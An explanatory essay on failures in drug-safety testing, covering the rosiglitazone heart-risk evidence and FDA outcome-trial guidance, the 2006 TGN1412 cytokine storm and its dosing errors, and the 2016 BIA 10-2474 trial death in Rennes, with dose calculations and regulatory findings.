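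The pattern of harm also varied between studies. In RECORD, patients on rosiglitazone had more heart attacks and fewer strokes than the control group. In the Medicare study, rosiglitazone users had 27% more strokes than pioglitazone users but almost the same rate of heart attacks. Another comparison of the two drugs, in 36,628 patients, showed no difference in heart attacks, heart failure and deaths combined. If the drug damaged arteries in a simple way, its effects on heart attacks and strokes should be more consistent across studies.

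Uneven dropout rates may have exaggerated the risk in the short trials. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, a 2026 statistics paper, examines data from 54 rosiglitazone trials. In 66% of them, a larger share of the control group than of the rosiglitazone group left early. If trial staff stopped recording events when patients left, they would have followed the control patients for less time and counted fewer of their heart attacks.

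The evidence as a whole supports a real increase in heart failure and leaves a small increase in heart attacks possible. It does not support confident claims that rosiglitazone caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, or that RECORD proved it safe. Restricting the drug was still defensible while pioglitazone was available, although pioglitazone also causes heart failure. The regulators made a more serious mistake earlier, when they let millions of people take rosiglitazone while the only large trial meant to assess its risk to the heart was poorly designed to do so.

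### Heart-outcome trials for new diabetes drugs

Nissen and Wolski had also questioned whether the FDA should approve diabetes drugs on blood sugar alone. In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance that kept HbA1c as the main evidence of benefit but asked companies to rule out a large increase in heart risk. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of cardiovascular events was below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company had to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

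The difference between the limits has a large effect on the size of a trial. If the drug has no real effect on the heart and the two groups are equal, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of passing a limit *m* is roughly:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln *m*)²

This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events require about 30,000 patient-years, far more than companies used to collect before approval.

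Rosiglitazone might have passed the test that criticism of it led to. In RECORD, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined was 0.93, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.15, and the upper end was well below both limits. But meeting a numerical limit does not make up for missed events or an open-label design.

Companies ran more than a dozen large trials under the guidance, and these generally ruled out a 30% increase in the combined risk. They also revealed benefits and a harm that trials measuring only blood sugar would have missed. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* describes a 2015 trial in which an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys remove sugar in the urine, unexpectedly showed a benefit for heart failure. Later trials found that some drugs of another class, the GLP-1 drugs, reduced the combined rate of heart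 attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. But in a 2013 trial, patients on saxagliptin, a diabetes drug of a third class, had 27% more admissions for heart failure than patients on placebo.

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a different standard in draft. Companies would no longer have to meet the limits of 1.8 and 1.3 for every new diabetes drug. They would instead test each drug for at least 4,000 patient-years before approval and include more patients who were old or had heart or kidney disease. If 2% of patients had a cardiovascular event each year, there would be about 80 events on the drug, or about 160 in all with a control group of the same size. That would usually be enough to rule out an 80% increase in risk but not a 30% increase, which was roughly the size of the signal in GSK's pooled analysis.

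## TGN1412: safety tests that could not detect the harm

TGN1412 made people visibly ill in about an hour, whereas trials in tens of thousands of people have not settled whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. On 13 March 2006 six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, and within 16 hours all six were in intensive care. The MHRA, the British regulator that had approved the trial, later found that the drug was properly made and that the doctors had followed the approved plan. The German sponsor, TeGenero, had tested the drug in monkeys and on human cells and seen no danger. Neither test could have revealed the harm, because the drug did not act in the monkeys or the cell tests as it does in the human body.

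### How the antibody activates T cells

TGN1412 is a monoclonal antibody, a laboratory-made protein that binds to one target. It binds to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals before it acts. The first comes when its T-cell receptor recognises a fragment of a particular microbe or other material, and the second when CD28 binds to partner molecules on the cell that presents the fragment. Only a few T cells recognise any given fragment, so the first signal keeps the response small and specific.

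Most antibodies against CD28 can replace only the second signal. TGN1412 binds to an unusual part of CD28 and activates T cells without the first signal, as the immunologist Peter Lachmann explains in a chapter of the Royal Statistical Society's report on the trial. Antibodies that do this are called superagonists. A later review, *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, adds that the T cell still needs the faint background signal that its receptor always produces. CD28 is on nearly all CD4 T cells, which help other immune cells, and on about half of CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells. TGN1412 could therefore activate most of a person's T cells at once.

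TeGenero wanted this effect because in rodents such antibodies had mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, and had eased autoimmune diseases. The company hoped to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a leukaemia in which patients lack working T cells. But ordinary T cells carry CD28 too, so it was odd that regulatory cells multiplied most. The scientists who developed the antibody proposed that it first stimulates all T cells, and that the ordinary ones then release interleukin-2, a signalling protein, or cytokine, that makes the regulatory cells multiply and bring the others under control. Lachmann thought this explanation should have suggested caution, because it meant that safety depended on a balance between two groups of cells that could easily differ between rats and humans.

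### 13 March 2006

Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a unit it rented at Northwick Park Hospital. At 8 a.m. its staff began infusing eight men at ten-minute intervals. Six received 0.1 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram and two received saline. Each infusion took three to six minutes. The sixth man on the drug received it at 9 a.m., an hour after the first.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the hospital doctors who later took over the men's care, published the timing of what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

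| Time after infusion | What happened to the six men on the drug |
|---|---|
| 50 to 95 minutes | Five had severe headaches and all six had back pain. Nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea followed |
| About 4 hours | Blood pressure fell in all six, and their hearts raced at up to 145 beats a minute |
| About 5 hours | Temperatures reached 39.5 to 40°C, and one man showed signs of respiratory failure |
| About 5½ hours | Parexel's staff gave the first dose of a steroid, to damp down inflammation |
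| 12 hours | The sickest man went onto a ventilator and into intensive care |
| 15½ to 16 hours | The other five followed him |
| 16 to 20 hours | All six had inflamed lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting |

The men were having a cytokine storm, a huge release of cytokines that makes blood vessels widen and leak, and can damage organs throughout the body. Their T cells also disappeared from the blood. Eight hours after infusion, the median count of lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells, had fallen by 97%. Parexel's staff did not know this at the time, because an outside laboratory analysed the samples.

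All six men needed a form of dialysis, and two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived. One man lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC's *TGN1412 10 years on*, a retrospective by the government laboratory that investigated the drug.

The first headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and the last dose of the drug came 60 minutes after the first, so the first man may already have been ill when Parexel treated the last one. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, a review of the case, writes that he was, but the published times do not establish it. The protocol did not specify any interval between doses. A two-hour pause after the first man would have been long enough to see him fall ill, and the other five would never have received the drug.

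### From a monkey dose to a human dose

TeGenero did its main safety tests in cynomolgus monkeys because the antibody binds well to their CD28 but poorly to rodent CD28. The monkeys received up to 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks and showed no sign of illness. TeGenero therefore took 50 mg/kg as the **no observed adverse effect level** (NOAEL), the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals.

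Sponsors usually calculate a first human dose from the NOAEL. The FDA's standard method divides the monkey dose by about 3.1 to allow for the difference in body size, which here gives 16 mg/kg. It then divides by a safety factor of at least 10, which gives 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, which was cautious by the customary standard. It was a sixteenth of what the method allowed and 1/500 of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

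The margin was smaller when measured from the highest dose that had no effect in monkeys. That dose was 0.3 mg/kg, according to Breckenridge (2006) in *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, a talk given for the MHRA, so the men received a third of it. At higher doses, the monkeys' T cells multiplied for a time, and two cytokines, interleukin-5 and interleukin-6, rose about 9-fold at 5 mg/kg and 18-fold at 50 mg/kg, though individual animals varied widely. TNF-alpha and interferon-gamma, two cytokines that drive inflammation, did not rise. TeGenero did not consider the increases important.

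A dose based on the NOAEL makes most sense for a drug whose dangers are separate from its purpose, such as a painkiller that damages the liver at high doses. Lachmann points out that TGN1412's cytokine storm was not really a side effect, because the drug was designed to activate T cells and that activation caused the storm. It was therefore important to predict how strongly the first dose would activate human T cells, and looking for visible harm in monkeys did not show this.

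### How much of the target the first dose would cover

One way to estimate the strength of a dose is to calculate **receptor occupancy**, the share of the target molecules that have the drug bound to them. The protocol did not include this calculation, which needs only two numbers. One is the concentration of the drug in the blood, *C*. The other is the dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration at which the drug occupies half of its targets. A small *K* means that the drug binds tightly. The formula is:

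occupancy = *C* ÷ (*C* + *K*)

A 70 kg man would receive 7 mg of TGN1412. This dose, spread through about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, gives a concentration of 2.8 mg per litre. One nanomole of an antibody weighs about 0.15 mg, so *C* is 18.7 nanomoles per litre. For TGN1412, *K* is about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the occupancy is 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.9), or 91%.

Repeating the calculation for other doses shows why dividing by 500 gave so little protection. The table assumes that the drug binds equally well in monkeys and people and spreads through a similar volume of plasma per kilogram of body weight.

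| Dose (mg/kg) | What the dose was | Calculated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Highest dose in monkeys | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | No-effect level in monkeys | 97% |
| 0.1 | Dose in the London trial | 91% |
| 0.005 | Smallest dose expected to have an effect in people | 33% |
| 0.001 | One-hundredth of the London dose | 9% |

The monkeys had received far more antibody than could bind to their CD28 receptors, so a 500-fold cut in the dose mostly removed the surplus and lowered the calculated receptor occupancy by less than a tenth.

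The expert group that the British government set up after the trial, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, did a similar calculation and got an occupancy of 86.2% to 90.9%. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later described a way to measure occupancy on real cells and reported about 45% to 80% under the same conditions, so the simple formula may have overestimated it. Even 45% is high for the first human dose of a drug that switches immune cells on, because such a drug can have a strong effect without occupying all its targets.

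An alternative is to start with the smallest dose expected to have any effect in people, the **minimum anticipated biological effect level**, or MABEL. Researchers estimate it from receptor occupancy, the response of human cells to different concentrations, and animal studies of similar drugs. Breckenridge put it at 0.005 mg/kg for TGN1412, a twentieth of the dose the men received. Attarwala lists this method among those used to set the 0.1 mg/kg dose, but Breckenridge's figures show that it would have led to a much lower one.

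TeGenero could have done the occupancy calculation before the trial. Attarwala describes laboratory tests the company ran on how the antibody bound to CD28. Lachmann could not find a figure for how strongly it bound in humans or cynomolgus monkeys, but noted that laboratories can easily measure this.

### Repeating the tests

After the trial, the MHRA sent the remaining drug to the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), where scientists first repeated the tests that TeGenero had relied on. They found no contamination or formulation error, according to a presentation of the laboratory's work, *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster cytokine storm correlated with IL-2 release* (Stebbings, 2015). Standard tests on human blood cells showed no inflammatory reaction, and monkeys given between 0.1 and 50 mg/kg again came to no harm. TeGenero's reassuring results were therefore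 genuine, and a regulator who ordered an independent repeat would have got the same ones.

In the standard test, scientists add the antibody to human blood cells in liquid. NIBSC's staff then tried drying it onto the plastic first, with a hair dryer, and the cells reacted more strongly than they did to the most powerful stimulant in the laboratory. NIBSC calls the observation serendipitous. In the test that the laboratory went on to develop, scientists coat each well of a plastic plate with one microgram of antibody for an hour and then add white cells from human blood. Stebbings gives these average amounts of cytokine, in picograms per millilitre:

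| Antibody on the plastic | Interferon-gamma | TNF-alpha | Interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive control of TGN1412's type | 3 | 25 | 10 |
| TGN1412 | 30,748 | 11,314 | 8,600 |
| Muromonab-CD3 | 18,013 | 9,855 | 2,781 |
| Inactive control of alemtuzumab's type | 59 | 726 | 42 |
| Alemtuzumab | 89 | 1,972 | 42 |

Muromonab-CD3, also called OKT3, is an older antibody that activates T cells through the T-cell receptor, and doctors already knew it could cause a cytokine storm. TGN1412 triggered the release of about as much TNF-alpha as muromonab-CD3 but three times as much interleukin-2. Stebbings concludes that the severity of the men's reaction was related to interleukin-2.

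Alemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug that also causes cytokine release in patients, triggered no more interleukin-2 release than its control. It belongs to a group of antibodies that act mainly on natural killer cells, a different kind of white cell. For drugs that do not work like TGN1412, Stebbings recommends using the liquid test to measure some cytokines, including TNF-alpha. A laboratory that used only the new test could therefore underestimate the danger of the next harmful antibody if it worked differently from TGN1412.

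The plastic probably matters because it holds the antibody still, as some cells in the body do. The stem of an antibody can attach to Fc receptors, molecules on the surface of several kinds of immune cell. In a lymph node, cells with these receptors are packed closely around T cells and could hold TGN1412 in place while its arms pull several CD28 molecules together. This seldom happens when blood cells are suspended in liquid in a dish. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, argues that scientists underestimated the role of Fc receptors in the disaster.

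### Why the monkeys stayed well

TeGenero had justified its choice of animal by the similarity between monkey and human CD28. Critics later questioned this similarity, and Attarwala cites a claim that part of the molecule differed by up to 4%. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports the CD28 gene sequences of 14 rhesus and 11 cynomolgus monkeys. The part of the molecule outside the cell, where the antibody binds, was identical to the human one in all 25 animals. TGN1412 also bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that is an early sign of activation. TeGenero had therefore been wrong to infer from similar binding that the drug would have the same effect in monkeys as in humans.

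Monkey blood cells did not react in NIBSC's new test as human cells had. *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (2010), published four years after the trial, gives a likely reason. It reports experiments that sorted T cells by type and measured which ones released cytokines. In human blood, the main source was CD4 effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and respond quickly when they meet it again. These cells carry CD28 in humans but not in any species TeGenero had used for safety tests, so in those animals the antibody had nothing to bind to on the cells that did the most damage in people.

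This evidence comes from cells in a laboratory. It explains well why tests in monkeys could not have predicted the cytokine storm, but it cannot show how much of the men's illness this one type of cell caused.

Healthy monkeys were therefore weak evidence that any dose was safe for humans, and testing more of them would have made the result look more certain but no more relevant. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, NIBSC's first paper on the drug, concluded that TGN1412 is not a superagonist in monkeys and that the men had received close to the dose that most stimulates the human immune system.

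### What the reviewers had and what they asked

Three MHRA assessors wrote reports on the application. One covered the quality of the drug, one the laboratory and animal work, and one the medical plan. The German regulator also approved the trial.

The assessor who reviewed the animal work described TGN1412 as the first universal growth factor for T cells that doctors could use in the body. The assessor also noticed that it had been much less active in rhesus monkeys than a sister antibody with a different stem, and suggested that Fc receptors might explain the difference. The comparison involved only three animals, but it was a clue to the mechanism that NIBSC found by chance months later, and the regulator's own report contained it before the trial.

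The medical assessor did not ask why the trial would use healthy volunteers rather than patients, or how long the doctors would wait between dosing one man and the next. The report described the balance of benefit and risk as "favourable", although healthy volunteers could not benefit medically. It did not specifically discuss a cytokine storm, even though TeGenero had raised the possibility in the investigator's brochure by analogy with OKT3. The company wrote there that "appropriate counter-measures must be taken" but did not say what they were.

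The ethics committee asked for a clinical immunologist's opinion on the toxicology report and received three replies. Only one dealt with the design of the trial, and it came on TeGenero's letterhead. Its author considered the risk of a cytokine storm low and promised close monitoring, and the committee accepted this. The committee had also complained that the information sheet for volunteers was too technical. In the simplified version, the words "cytokine release" no longer appeared among the possible side effects.

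Neither body was unusually lax by the standards of the time. The Royal Statistical Society used a freedom of information request to obtain the designs of other first-in-human trials that the MHRA had approved. In those that compared a drug with a placebo or other control in healthy volunteers, the typical first group also had eight people, six of them on the drug. The regulators' model application for sponsors did not ask for an interval between dosing one volunteer and the next either.

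### Unforeseeable, or calculable beforehand?

The MHRA concluded that an unpredicted biological action of the drug was the most likely cause, as The Scientist reported. TeGenero also called the side effects "unpredicted". A good deal of evidence supports this. In 2006 nobody knew that CD28 was missing from monkey memory cells, and the standard test on human cells had given no warning. The occupancy calculation would not necessarily have alarmed anyone who trusted the monkey results, because the monkeys had stayed well with nearly all of their CD28 covered for weeks.

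But there were good reasons to doubt the monkey results. In November 2005, a month before TeGenero applied, the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned in a report that most monoclonal antibodies are so specific to their human target that they have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. MHRA staff had contributed to the report in a personal capacity. And OKT3, another antibody that activates T cells, had already caused cytokine storms in people.

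Some later accounts say that a patient had fallen ill about ten years earlier after receiving a related antibody treatment, and that nobody had published the case. Duff's group recommended sharing information about unpublished trials and their adverse reactions, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. That recommendation is consistent with the accounts but does not confirm them. Without details of the drug, dose and symptoms, nobody can tell whether the case would have changed anyone's mind. The argument against TeGenero does not depend on the case, because the company's own brochure cited OKT3.

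The severity of the reaction was therefore hard to predict, but the main sources of risk could have been identified beforehand. A simple calculation from the drug's binding strength would have shown that the first dose would cover most of the target. The assessors knew that the drug was the first of its kind, and TeGenero had named the specific danger. Treating one man and waiting a few hours before treating the others would have protected the other five even if every calculation had been wrong.

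### What the two expert groups recommended

Duff's group published its final report, with 22 recommendations, in December 2006. According to Pharmafile's *Closer scrutiny for high-risk clinical trials* (2006), the report criticised the testing done before the trial, even though TeGenero had met the regulatory requirements. For drugs of this kind, the group wanted researchers to give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before giving it to anyone else. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the group also thought patients might sometimes be more suitable than healthy volunteers when a drug affects the immune system. It asked regulators to seek independent expert advice before approving high-risk trials. The MHRA had already begun doing this in May 2006, when it started requiring an opinion on such trials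 from the Commission on Human Medicines, a panel of outside experts. The sponsors of six other trials agreed to suspend their plans until the panel had given its advice.

Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* quotes a critic who complained that the group had studied the science but not how the trial was conducted, which someone still needed to investigate. The criticism is fair, but Duff's remit was to advise on future trials, so his report was never likely to establish why the MHRA's medical assessor had not asked about the interval.

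The Royal Statistical Society's working party reported three months later and focused on how people had reasoned from the data. It found that in the brochure TeGenero had repeatedly treated the absence of an effect as a reason to proceed. The working party argued that researchers should assume a drug is harmful until the evidence is strong enough to overturn that assumption. It also objected that TeGenero had often described results in words, or given single figures with no measure of uncertainty.

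The working party proposed two ratings for each test: confidence that the test measures what it should, and confidence that the result carries over to people. The overall rating can be no higher than the lower of the two. By this rule, the monkey studies of TGN1412 would have rated low however well TeGenero had run them, because nobody had experience translating such results to humans.

It also used an invented example that shows why the interval between volunteers matters so much. Two researchers, Smith and Jones, both put the chance that a new drug will harm the first volunteer at about 0.9%. Jones is sure of that figure. Smith is 99% confident that the drug is very safe, with a risk of 0.1%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it harms 80% of the people who take it:

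0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009

Now suppose the first volunteer falls ill. Jones still puts the risk to the second at 0.9%. Smith raises the probability that the drug is the dangerous kind from 1% to 89%, and so puts the risk to the second volunteer at about 71%.

A first-in-human trial of a new kind of drug is much more like Smith's case. If six people receive the drug together, Jones would consider it practically impossible for all six to be harmed. For Smith the chance is 0.01 × 0.8⁶, or about 1 in 380. If the doctors wait after dosing each person, they can stop at the first illness. Waiting does not reduce the first volunteer's risk, so the working party also wanted a numerical justification of the starting dose and an estimate of its uncertainty.

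The working party also recommended that sponsors and the MHRA each classify the risk of every dose independently, and that a high rating rule out healthy volunteers. Trials with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm should take place only in hospitals with full specialist care. Volunteers should have insurance, which mattered because TeGenero went bankrupt after the trial. The working party also wanted regulators to pool the results of early trials. When it first asked the MHRA for such data, the agency refused on grounds of cost, because its database of trial designs shared no identifiers with its database of adverse reactions.

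### The 2007 guideline and the antibody's return

In March 2007 the European Medicines Agency released draft rules for high-risk first-in-human trials. Its *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* (2007) linked them directly to the London trial. The final guideline took effect that September. Applied Clinical Trials reported that sponsors now had to discuss how the drug works, what its target does and whether the animals they had tested were relevant to people. For high-risk drugs, the guideline called for sponsors to calculate a starting dose from the minimum anticipated biological effect, and to use the lowest result if different methods gave different doses. It also called for volunteers in the first group to receive the drug one after another, with time to observe each.

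These rules addressed the errors in the TGN1412 trial quite precisely. They left the sponsor more discretion over raising the dose after the first group, the stage at which a volunteer died in the BIA 10-2474 trial in 2016.

The Russian company TheraMAB later took over TGN1412, renamed it TAB08, and tested it again in healthy volunteers. The trial began at 0.0001 mg/kg, a thousandth of the London dose, and rose in steps to 0.007 mg/kg. By the simple formula, these doses would cover between 1% and about 40% of the CD28 in the blood. No volunteer had a cytokine storm. At the higher doses, blood levels of interleukin-10, a cytokine that restrains inflammation, went up without a matching rise in inflammatory cytokines. One would expect this if the drug was activating regulatory T cells, as TeGenero had hoped.

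The top dose was slightly above the 0.005 mg/kg that Breckenridge had calculated for the original trial. If TeGenero had started at that dose, the six men would probably have stayed well, and the doctors might have seen the first signs of an effect in the men's blood before considering a larger dose. TheraMAB later tested the antibody in people with rheumatoid arthritis.

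## BIA 10-2474: a fatal trial that met the rules

Ten years after the TGN1412 trial, another first-in-human trial seriously harmed volunteers, though the harm took much longer to appear. In January 2016 a healthy volunteer in Rennes, in north-western France, fell ill on his fifth day of taking an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474, and he died within days. Four others who had taken the same daily dose developed neurological symptoms, and scans showed brain damage in three of them. Bial, a Portuguese company, sponsored the trial, and Biotrial, a French contract company, ran it.

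Two official investigations reported that spring. The French medicines agency, ANSM, which had approved the trial, asked twelve experts to explain the accident, and they set out their findings in ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016). *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), written for the government's social affairs inspectorate, examined how ANSM had approved the trial and how the companies had run it. Both investigations concluded that the trial's design broke no rule, but thought the rules had protected the volunteers poorly.

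### Why selectivity matters

BIA 10-2474 blocks fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH), an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a chemical messenger made by the body. Anandamide acts on the same brain receptor as the main active substance in cannabis. Blocking FAAH makes anandamide accumulate, which Bial hoped would relieve pain from damaged nerves. Companies had already developed about ten other FAAH inhibitors, and the experts knew of no brain damage from any of them. None had reached the market, often because they did too little for patients.

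FAAH is one of about 300 related enzymes called serine hydrolases, so a drug designed to bind it may also bind others. A drug's selectivity for FAAH is the concentration that blocks half of another enzyme's activity divided by the concentration that blocks half of FAAH's. ANSM's expert committee put this ratio at 50 to 100 for BIA 10-2474. Pfizer's FAAH inhibitor PF-04457845 blocks half of FAAH's activity at 7.2 nanomoles per litre, but blocks half the activity of about twenty other hydrolases only above 100,000 nanomoles per litre, a ratio of around 14,000. Bial had tested its drug on only three serine hydrolases besides FAAH, so nobody knew the ratio for most of the family.

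The receptor occupancy formula from the TGN1412 case shows what these ratios mean as the dose rises. Here *K* is the concentration that blocks half of an enzyme's activity.

| Concentration of the drug | FAAH blocked | Other enzyme blocked, ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to block half of FAAH | 50% | 2% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 99 times as much | 99% | 66% | 50% | 0.7% |
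| 990 times as much | 99.9% | 95% | 91% | 7% |

Between the last two rows, the effect on FAAH hardly changes, while a drug with a ratio of 100 goes from blocking half of the other enzyme to nearly all of it. The real figures for BIA 10-2474 would differ, because it forms a lasting bond with FAAH and its effect rises from almost nothing to almost complete over an unusually narrow range of concentrations. Even so, once a drug has blocked its target, more of it can only act on other targets.

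### From 0.25 mg to 50 mg a day

The plan was to enrol 128 volunteers aged 18 to 55. In the first part of the trial, which began in July 2015, eight groups of eight people took a single dose: 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 100 mg. Six people in each group received the drug and two a placebo. For the first group, Biotrial used **sentinel dosing**, giving one person the drug and one a placebo, then waiting 24 hours before treating the other six. In each later group, all eight people took their doses together. Nobody had a serious reaction, even at 100 mg. Twelve more volunteers took 40 mg twice, once fasting and once after a fatty breakfast, without serious harm.

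The starting dose was cautious, at 1/400 of the highest. The committee criticized the top of the range. Bial had set the limit at 100 mg, and the committee calculated almost the same figure, 96 mg, from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals (the NOAEL). The lowest NOAEL in the longer studies was 10 mg/kg a day, in rats. Dividing by about 6.2 to adjust for body size gives 1.6 mg/kg, or 96 mg for a 60 kg person.

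But the animal studies also supported a much lower limit. In monkeys, 0.3 mg/kg was enough for the maximum effect on FAAH. The committee calculated from this that 10 to 40 mg would block the enzyme completely in a person. The Rennes volunteers were even more sensitive: 0.25 mg blocked about half of FAAH's activity and 5 mg blocked almost all of it. The planned maximum was about 20 times that second dose.

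Nobody could have known this when ANSM approved the trial, because the drug had never been given to a human. The committee thought the companies should have revised their plan once the volunteers' results came in, and called the 100 mg limit "absolutely excessive". An early trial has reason to exceed the effective dose, because it is supposed to find the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one, and some future patients will absorb more of the drug or clear it slowly. D'Autume and Duhamel accepted that purpose but questioned whether it needed a margin of 10 to 20 times.

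In October 2015 Biotrial began giving the drug daily for ten days, again to groups of six with two more on placebo:

| Daily dose | Dates | Total dose for each person | Multiple of the dose that blocks almost all FAAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 6 to 15 October | 25 mg | 0.5 |
| 5 mg | 28 October to 6 November | 50 mg | 1 |
| 10 mg | 17 to 26 November | 100 mg | 2 |
| 20 mg | 9 to 18 December | 200 mg | 4 |
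| 50 mg | 6 to 11 January 2016 | 250 or 300 mg | 10 |
| 100 mg | Planned, but never given | 1,000 mg | 20 |

The dose doubled at each step until the last, when it increased by a factor of 2.5. The committee thought it was common sense to use smaller increases as the dose approached the dangerous range.

Bial and Biotrial chose the 50 mg dose jointly, without blood measurements from the 20 mg group. The protocol allowed them to use results from two dose levels back, because the laboratory needed time to analyse the samples. They relied on the 10 mg group, in which repeated dosing had multiplied the amount of drug in the blood by about 1.7. If the same happened at 50 mg, the volunteers would have about as much drug in their blood as after a single 85 mg dose (50 × 1.7). Six people had taken a single 100 mg dose without harm, so the 50 mg dose looked safe.

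That reasoning assumed the body would clear a large dose as efficiently as a small one. In the single-dose groups, exposure had risen faster than the dose somewhere between 40 and 100 mg, probably because the processes that remove the drug had reached their limit. In the 100 mg group, half of the drug left the blood in about 10 hours. At that rate, about 81% would be gone before the next daily dose, and levels should stop rising after two or three days. But in some volunteers on 50 mg a day, levels were still rising slowly at the fifth and sixth doses.

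The 20 mg group had shown the same pattern more weakly. Seeing those results might have led to a smaller dose increase, though Bial disputed the committee's interpretation and said the differences between volunteers were ordinary in size. Bial's calculation also used averages from six people, which are a poor guide to the person who clears the drug most slowly.

### The sixth dose

On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day of dosing at 50 mg, one volunteer reported a minor complaint at about 9 a.m. Two hours later he had different symptoms, which soon passed. In retrospect, they could have been signs of a brain problem. A doctor saw him walking about in mid-afternoon and did not examine him. At about 6.30 p.m. other volunteers alerted the staff to his condition. The doctor on duty found alarming signs, and the university hospital registered him at 9.28 p.m. In its transfer letter, Biotrial mentioned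 a possible link with the drug.

His score on the Glasgow coma scale, which runs from 15 for a fully alert person down to 3, fell from 14 at 5.12 a.m. to 8 at 9.56 a.m. At 8 a.m., Biotrial's staff gave the remaining seven volunteers, five of whom were on the drug, their sixth dose. About an hour later, the staff telephoned the hospital for news. They told d'Autume and Duhamel that they had expected the man to come back, that the hospital had not called, and that nobody had thought to ask sooner.

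The companies suspended dosing that afternoon. Between 13 and 15 January the other five volunteers on the drug also entered hospital, one of them without symptoms. Those who were ill had headaches, and some had poor coordination, memory problems or reduced consciousness. ANSM learned of the case on 14 January, four days after the first man's admission.

D'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failings. Biotrial had not checked on the sick man before dosing the others. It had not told them what had happened or asked whether they still consented. The two companies had also taken too long to inform ANSM. Biotrial replied that the hospital had a duty to keep it informed, that no doctor had yet established a link with the drug, and that no regulation required new consent after every adverse event. The inspectors accepted that the rules were vague on some of these points but rejected the defence,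 because Biotrial had raised the possible link in its own letter and would have learned from a telephone call that the man was deteriorating.

The protocol did not specify what staff should do after a single serious event. It required the companies to stop raising the dose only if at least four of the six volunteers given the drug in a group had severe reactions of the same kind. Other trials of similar drugs paused dose increases when a third of the volunteers had such reactions, and at least one did so after any serious event.

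Nobody can tell whether the sixth dose made the other volunteers' illness worse, because they had already taken five. The usual sentinel dosing would not have protected them. A pause of a few hours would have spared five men in London, but in Rennes the harm took five days to appear. A volunteer who started one day ahead would have fallen ill when the others had already taken four doses. The committee later recommended staggering repeated doses, but the length of the gap matters as much as having one, and in Rennes the first volunteer would have needed a head start of about a week.

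### Fifty-seven days of review

Biotrial applied to ANSM on Bial's behalf on 30 April 2015 and received authorisation 57 days later, on 26 June. The agency's assessors had asked about possible impurities, the drug's binding to human FAAH, its binding to other enzymes and receptors, and how human tissue broke it down. They had also asked for clarification of a test for genetic damage, an assessment of whether light might make the drug toxic, and stricter rules on contraception. Bial answered so promptly that d'Autume and Duhamel inferred it already had the data. They observed that companies seldom volunteer more than the rules or the regulator require, since extra data can lead to extra questions and delay.

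ANSM had therefore asked about the drug's selectivity, and poor selectivity later became the main suspected cause of the harm. The agency accepted an answer based on a standard set of tests that covered relatively few targets. The expert committee thought a broad screen for proteins the drug binds to would probably have given useful information.

Neither the assessors nor the ethics committee in Brest that also reviewed the trial asked about dose escalation. The inspectors regretted this but did not think it made the approval improper. ANSM's clinical assessor used an outdated template for the report, which may partly explain the omission. The current version would have required the assessor to take a position on the intervals between doses and between groups, and on whether volunteers should receive the drug one after another.

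Bial had judged that the drug was not high-risk, and ANSM did not challenge this. The judgement mattered because the 2007 European guideline reserved its strictest precautions for high-risk drugs. Bial argued that other drugs of the same class had not proved particularly toxic in people, that it understood how the drug worked, and that the animal studies had shown no warning signs. The first argument was weaker than it looked, because at least part of the class's good safety record came from compounds such as Pfizer's, which were far more selective than BIA 10-2474.

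The ethics committee did raise some useful points. It noticed that the rules on volunteers' cannabis use contradicted each other, and Biotrial deleted one. It also asked Biotrial to have the information sheets for the later parts of the trial approved again once the companies had chosen the doses. Biotrial declined, saying the timetable was very tight. Volunteers in the repeated-dose groups learned their daily dose only by word of mouth, and their consent forms did not list the planned dose increases.

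This committee depended heavily on Biotrial, which had submitted 55 of the 72 drug trials the committee reviewed between 2013 and 2015. Its members were volunteers, supported by a half-time secretary and a half-time scientific assistant. D'Autume and Duhamel found that local institutions keen to attract research were putting strong pressure on Brittany's ethics committees. None of this broke the rules at the time.

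### The investigator's brochure

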